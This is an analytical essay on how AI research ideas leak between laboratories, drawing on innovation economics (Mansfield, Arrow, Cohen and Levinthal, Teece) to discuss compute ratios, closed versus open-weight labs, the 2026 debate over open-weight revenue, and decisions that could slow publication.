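Copying something still takes work after a competitor learns how it works. *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarises Mansfield's work on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators spent 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long to get from the first applied research to the sale of the product. But for about half the products, the imitator took either less than 40% of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator. Competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

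For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator's specialised experience had given it know-how that no patent disclosed. Zhipu's trouble combining latent attention with Muon is a small example of the same problem.

Important techniques took much longer to spread through whole industries. In coal, steel, railways and brewing, it generally took more than ten years from a technique's first commercial use until every major American firm had begun using it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, by Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, found that the most common delay before one firm cited another's work was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 for technology. But firms can use a method for years before they cite it, and in AI many would never cite it.

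## What private research is worth when ideas spread

Economists have been trying since the 1950s to explain why firms keep paying for research when rivals often learn the results within a year or so. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Richard Nelson pointed out that a firm can't predict where a basic discovery will be useful, so much of the benefit goes to others. A firm that makes many kinds of product is more likely to find a use for an unexpected discovery itself, but if it considers only its own profits, it will still do less basic research than society would want. Google had more uses for the transformer than almost anyone when it published the design in 2017, but OpenAI built ChatGPT on it.

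Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explained why an inventor can't simply sell an idea. Buyers don't know what an idea is worth until they have heard it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Because passing on an idea costs next to nothing, society does best if everyone can use existing ideas for free, but a firm that expected to give its ideas away would have little reason to pay for developing them. Arrow doubted that the law could fix this, because using an idea in a product tends to reveal part of it and people who change jobs take knowledge with them. As his argument would suggest, AI laboratories rarely sell each other training methods but pay enormous sums to hire people who know them.

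A lab that copies ideas can end up ahead of the lab that develops them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks on one scale and estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. Suppose a leader spends 80% of its chips on experiments, the share Lambert cites, and the rest on its final training run. A follower with the same number of chips copies every idea six months late and uses all its chips for training. The leader's methods are √6, or about 2.4, times as efficient, but its run is only a fifth as large, so the follower gets about twice as much effective computation. On these assumptions, the leader comes out ahead only if its ideas stay private for more than about 11 months.

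### Why followers do research too

Real followers, such as MiniMax and Zhipu, still spend heavily on experiments of their own. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave the standard explanation in *Innovation and Learning* (1989). A firm's own research produces new ideas, and it also builds the firm's absorptive capacity, its ability to recognise and use ideas from elsewhere. In their model, a firm's stock of useful knowledge is

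z = M + γ·(θ·R + T)

where M is the firm's own research, R is its rivals' research, θ is the share of that research that leaks, and T is knowledge from universities and other outside sources. Absorptive capacity is γ, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with M.

Suppose rivals do 10 units of research, half of it leaks, and T is zero. A firm that does one unit itself and has a γ of 0.6 ends up with 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 units. A firm that does no research may have a γ close to zero and learn almost nothing. Leaks therefore give a firm reasons both to do research and to avoid it. Which reason is stronger depends on how hard the outside knowledge is to use. Muon's ten lines of code are easy to copy, but Zhipu needed its own experiments to make Muon work with latent attention. In the example with 2.4-fold better methods, a follower that had to spend half its chips on experiments would only match the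 leader.

Nathan Rosenberg's *Why Do Firms Do Basic Research (with Their Own Money)?* (1990) compares basic research to an admission ticket to outside science. A firm needs active researchers to judge which outside results matter, and scientists elsewhere are more willing to talk to people who have something to tell them. Rosenberg also thought that being first could be profitable enough to justify the research, even if the firm couldn't keep rivals out permanently.

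David Teece argued in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, meaning the factories, sales staff, service network or brand needed to make, sell and support it. For example, the British company EMI began selling the first CT scanner in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and repairs, which larger medical suppliers were better placed to provide, and EMI left the business within about eight years.

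In AI, the complementary assets include chips, data centres, existing customers and popular products. OpenAI and Google own many of these, so they can profit more from a published method than the company that published it. Teece also noted that a trade secret works only if the firm can sell the product without revealing how it was made, as it usually can with industrial processes. A closed model sold through an interface meets that condition very well, whereas a company that publishes its weights reveals at least the architecture.

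### Working out the compute ratio

Comparing companies with many chips to companies with few, Epoch AI points out that a better method helps a small laboratory catch up only if it helps that laboratory more than the large one. If both gain equally, a tenfold gap in computing power remains tenfold.

Suppose a closed laboratory has 10 units of compute and an open one has 1. The table shows each laboratory's compute multiplied by the gain from a 2x idea.

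| What happens | Closed laboratory | Open laboratory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the idea | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| The open laboratory finds it and keeps it | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| The open laboratory publishes it and the closed one adopts it | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| The closed laboratory finds it first and keeps it | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| The open laboratory then finds it too | 20 | 2 | 10 |

If the open laboratory keeps its idea private, it halves the ratio between the two laboratories. Publishing the idea lets the closed laboratory adopt it too, which restores the ratio. In the "secret sauce" study's equation, the difference between two models' scores depends only on this ratio. When both laboratories adopt the idea, their scores each rise by 0.24 in log-odds and the difference stays at 0.79, whereas it would have fallen to 0.55 if the open laboratory had not published.

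The table also shows why the closed laboratory's existing knowledge matters so much. In the last case, the closed laboratory has the idea anyway, so the open laboratory loses nothing to it by publishing.

With several open laboratories the effect is much larger. Suppose five of them have one unit of compute each, and each finds a different 2x idea. If they keep their ideas private, each has 2 units of effective compute. If they publish, each can have up to 2⁵ = 32, although in practice some ideas would overlap and the gain would be smaller. A closed laboratory that had none of the five ideas would go from 10 to 320, so the open laboratories would have 16 times as much effective compute as before, but the closed laboratory's advantage would grow from fivefold to tenfold. If the closed laboratory already had all five ideas, it would stay at 320, and its advantage would fall from 160-fold to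 tenfold. Open laboratories therefore have good reason to share if they believe the closed ones are well ahead in methods, and less reason if they believe the lead comes from chips.

Some ideas also work better in larger training runs, and Epoch AI gives the transformer as an example. If an idea is worth 2x to the open laboratory and 3x to the closed one, publishing it widens the closed laboratory's lead from tenfold to fifteenfold. A small laboratory can try an unusual design without risking a giant training run, but Epoch AI still expects the companies with the most computing power to find most of the important ideas, because they can run more experiments and pay better. It estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

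### Progress that closed laboratories haven't published

Until recently, outsiders had little direct evidence of how much closed laboratories were improving their methods. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports how well the company's base models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. It uses log-perplexity, which is the same as pretraining loss and falls as predictions improve. Log-perplexity was 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's models began solving long-standing mathematical problems at about 0.76. On average, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among about 2.7 equally likely options, compared with about 2.1 for a model at 0.76.

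The evaluation group METR found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, since each further improvement normally takes a larger increase in computation. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

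This is good evidence that OpenAI has something its rivals can't read about, but we can't tell from loss figures whether the gains come from better methods or larger runs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI concedes that the sample is small. It is also all code, so the models may have improved less on other text.

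Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, addressed the first difficulty in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, adds that many used far fewer.

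For comparison, DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ operations to pretrain its V4 Pro model. Most of the Claude models therefore had at most about ten times as much training computation as a leading open-weight model, and some probably had much less than that. The chips used for final training runs can't explain all of Anthropic's lead. But Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic uses much of its extra computing power for experiments, and most of the results stay inside the company.

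Pretraining loss also misses a large part of private research. According to IT之家, Kaplan compared loss with scores on the version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's test | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 came almost entirely after pretraining, from reinforcement learning and whatever else OpenAI did at that stage.

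### Many small gains and know-how

Results from Magic, a small company that builds models for writing code, are another argument that private research keeps its value. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a method that needs less than a tenth of the computation used for leading open-weight base models. One of its models matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the operations, for roughly $500,000. A run ten times as large, costing about $4 million, produced a model that predicted text better than any available open base model. Magic measured prediction on code, research papers and mathematical reasoning kept out of training. Depending on the test, its method used 15 to 127 times less computation than the large open models.

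The size of the saving depends partly on the training data. Magic favours software and AI research in its data, and a model trained less on local news and law will look more efficient on tests of code. But Magic also beat the open models on mathematical reasoning and research papers in general, so data selection probably doesn't explain the whole saving.

What Magic did is harder to copy than Muon. The saving came from tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, and the gains multiplied. Thirty improvements of 8% each would be enough for a tenfold saving, since 1.08³⁰ is about 10. A rival who learned one of them from a new recruit or a conversation would gain 8%.

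Magic also had to find out which changes to keep. Many ideas that helped tiny models, such as those in the nanoGPT speedrun, did nothing for big ones. So for every change it trained three models, the largest with about a hundred times the computation of the smallest, and kept the change only if the trend suggested it would help at scale. Before this work could start, the team spent a long time finding bugs and stabilising training because its early large runs kept failing. Engineers who have done this work know things that papers seldom include. Economists call this tacit knowledge, and it made some of the products in Mansfield's study expensive to copy.

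But Magic, a company without a large stock of chips, found a tenfold saving that the best-known open laboratories had missed. If a small team could find that saving, OpenAI and Anthropic may have found much of it already, and other small teams may find it soon.

### How fast a private advantage leaks

The spread of reasoning models suggests that private research soon loses its value. OpenAI's gain from GPT-4o to o1 was among the largest on Kaplan's list, and other laboratories had similar models within four months, although OpenAI kept the method secret. Employees also keep moving between the same few companies, and expensive public runs such as Kimi K2 reveal findings that a laboratory might otherwise hope to keep to itself.

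In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which brought open-weight models closer to the frontier. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek* (2026) notes that Moonshot has about 300 employees and quotes Anika Somaia of DeepMind, who thinks a small laboratory "with taste" can cut the computation a frontier model needs. Lambert's *Kimi K3* suggests that part of the saving comes from following other laboratories, because catching up takes less computation than making a large new advance.

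K3 also gives some idea of which private research leaks fastest. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* estimates that the model was about six months behind the best closed models overall, closer in post-training and further behind in pretraining. It attributes the post-training result partly to distillation and partly to Moonshot studying other models' outputs and copying techniques. It also cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind. These are informed guesses, but they fit the fact that a closed model's customers can observe its behaviour but not its pretraining.

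Microsoft has already come close to OpenAI's loss figures. It reported that its MAI-2 base model scores 0.819 on the same test with the same tokenizer, in the same range as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. But Microsoft is OpenAI's longtime partner and had access to the test set, so its result doesn't show how quickly an outsider would match OpenAI's figures.

A short-lived secret can still be valuable if the laboratory keeps finding new ones. If a laboratory's methods become six times as efficient each year and each improvement reaches rivals six months later, its methods stay about 2.4 times as efficient as theirs. The advantage would be 1.6-fold with a three-month delay and sixfold with a one-year delay. If progress speeds up to 20-fold a year, a six-month delay gives a 4.5-fold advantage. thezvi made this point about K3, writing that the gap covers fewer months than before but "the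 months are denser now".

Automated research could speed things up in this way. Epoch AI expects that companies with more chips will be able to run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen the gap even if everyone's share of the world's chips stayed the same. Pachocki wrote that AI already helped design OpenAI's latest models, and that many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027. Rivals would have little chance to read about those advances before OpenAI used them.

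### The dispute over revenue

An open-weight release gives away ideas and also lets anyone sell the finished model. In July 2026, people in the industry began arguing over whether this would deprive frontier research of funding.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, started the argument on July 17 with a post on X, which onusoz (2026) reposted in full. Ball argued that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they deter further investment in AI. He expected that if companies couldn't recover what they spent on a model, the state would eventually have to provide AI as a public good, which he called "full AI communism". He thought Chinese companies published their weights partly out of conviction and partly because few customers would pay for a Chinese model that was behind the best.

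This argument applies Arrow's reasoning about ideas to trained weights. The Decoder noted that Ball has an interest in it because OpenAI sells closed models and was losing pricing power to companies like Moonshot. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that American companies were moving to cheaper Chinese models before K3 came out.

Lambert agreed with Ball that strong open models reduce the margins of closed laboratories, which leaves less profit to spend on the next model. They also agreed that investors expect the laboratories to be worth less in the long run, so new money is harder to raise. But Lambert thinks the resulting slowdown is good for society, because it gives people more time to deal with new capabilities and spreads power among more companies. He doesn't expect it to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable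 companies in the world.

In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson doubted that the margins would suffer so much. He pointed out that a downloaded model still costs money to run. K3's list price was $15 per million output tokens, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's $30, but K3 used more tokens for the same work. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task of $0.94 for K3 and $1.04 for Sol, a saving of only about 10%.

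Thompson expects that many kinds of AI work will become a commodity, meaning that buyers won't care whose model did it. In a commodity market, the price settles near the cost of the most expensive supplier that buyers still need. In his example, three suppliers can each produce 10 units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and buyers want 25 units at $20. The cheapest supplier earns a profit of $10 a unit, the next earns $5 and the last earns nothing.

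If the cheapest supplier in the example finds a private method that halves its cost, it makes $15 a unit instead of $10. If everyone learns the method, all costs halve, the price falls to about $10, and the same supplier makes $5 a unit, assuming buyers still want 25 units. Customers get most of the benefit. In a commodity market, then, research on efficiency is worth a great deal to a company that keeps it private, and much less once a rival publishes the same thing.

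Thompson believes the leading closed laboratories already have some of the lowest costs, because they have served models of a given ability for months before anyone else and use their best models to make the service cheaper. They also learn from customers' use, and programmers tend to stay with the coding tool they started with. These advantages are what Teece calls complementary assets, and a Chinese company does not give them away when it publishes its weights. Moonshot lacked the chips to serve its own customers.

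continuouswritting, in *Open-source communism*, replied to Ball along similar lines. Google, Microsoft and Meta all developed programming languages and gave them away without any trouble raising capital, because the value lay in the tools and developers around them. The analogy is weak on cost, since a new language doesn't need a training run costing tens of millions of dollars and a new language every few months. onusoz was briefer, writing that cartels speed progress up no more than sharing science slows it down, though he put this as sarcasm.

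The evidence so far favours Thompson, at least on investment. After the panic over DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, demand for computing power rose. Anthropic went public in November 2026, four months after K3, and raised about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. But chips were scarce throughout this period, and Thompson himself says the shortage keeps prices high. Ball's argument will get a fairer test when there are enough chips for open models to serve everyone who wants to use them.

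### Decisions that could slow the flow

The flow of ideas depends on decisions to publish, which can change. Closed laboratories already disclose less about their methods, and DeepMind reportedly delays sensitive papers by six months. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes pretraining figures like those Pachocki released as closely guarded trade secrets. He acknowledged that releasing them would help competitors, but thought the need for common safety limits outweighed this.

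The loss curves are a limited exception. Rivals now know that OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply from early 2026 and have a number to aim for, but they don't know how OpenAI did it. The announcement of o1 alone prompted other laboratories to look for the method behind it. If the same thing happens with pretraining, OpenAI will have given away more than it seems.

Companies that publish weights can stop. Meta kept Muse Spark closed for its first six months. Alibaba stopped releasing the weights of its most advanced models earlier in 2026, then announced in July that it would release the 2.4-trillion-weight Qwen3.8 Max. Thompson suspects that the reversal followed a speech by Xi Jinping that month in favour of open source. Baidu switched from closed to open models in 2025 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. With so few laboratories involved, one company's decision can noticeably change how much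 research becomes public.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this choice mathematically and mentions Muse Spark and gpt-oss as examples. In it, a developer sets its price and degree of openness, another company adapts the developer's model for an application, and a rival developer arrives later. Openness makes the first model cheaper to adapt, so more people use it, but also makes switching to the rival easier. Meanwhile, the application company gains experience that ties it to the first model.

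The best strategy depends on how strong that experience is:

- If experience counts for little, the developer can't keep its customer anyway. It opens the model fully and charges a high price while it can.
- If experience counts for more, the developer keeps the price high and restricts openness to make switching harder.
- If experience counts for a great deal, the developer lowers the price and opens up again, though not fully, because its customers will stay.

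Meta's change of direction roughly fits the move from the first strategy to the second, since it turned to closed models when it wanted to sell them, but it had never charged a high price for Llama. The economic model also leaves out what rivals learn about training from an open release. Including this would make secrecy more attractive, especially to a company that is ahead. Xu and colleagues also found that a law requiring full openness can backfire, because a developer that expects to lose its customers may raise its price and leave less room for adaptation.

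The Trump administration considered other measures in 2025, according to an Axios report quoted in Lambert's essay. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. The White House considered making American hosting companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models. Ball predicted that officials would prefer to scare off banks and other regulated companies with vague warnings rather than ban the models, and he thought this would be the government's best strategy. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council, saw K3 as an argument against regulating American AI. He said the danger was "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria".

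On July 24, a week after Ball's post, more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights increase competition, let customers avoid dependence on one supplier and help defend against cyberattacks. They asked for public computing power and shared datasets, and warned against premature restrictions. They also wanted lawmakers to treat distillation as a legitimate technique and deal separately with unlawful extraction from closed models.

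Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon signed the letter. OpenAI also signed, despite what its strategist had just written. Anthropic isn't listed as a signatory. The letter doesn't commit signatories to releasing anything, and it doesn't address Ball's question of who will pay for frontier research if prices fall. Among the signatories, cloud and chip companies probably have the most to gain, because they earn money whichever model people run.

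US restrictions on Chinese models would mainly affect companies that run the models, since a researcher at OpenAI could still read DeepSeek's papers. A Chinese decision to stop publishing would hurt the closed laboratories more. Sequoia Capital cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed limiting overseas access to advanced models, including unreleased ones, though they have announced no final policy. Xi's speech in July points the other way, but the government could change course if it came to see the models as a strategic asset.

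If laboratories stopped releasing weights but kept publishing papers, closed laboratories would still learn about new optimizers and forms of attention, but they could no longer check the claims against a working model. Outside researchers would lose the trained models they need for work such as YaRN. American companies that build on Chinese weights would suffer most. According to Sequoia Capital, Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier. These companies' products would keep running on weights they had already downloaded, but would fall further behind with each new generation of closed models.
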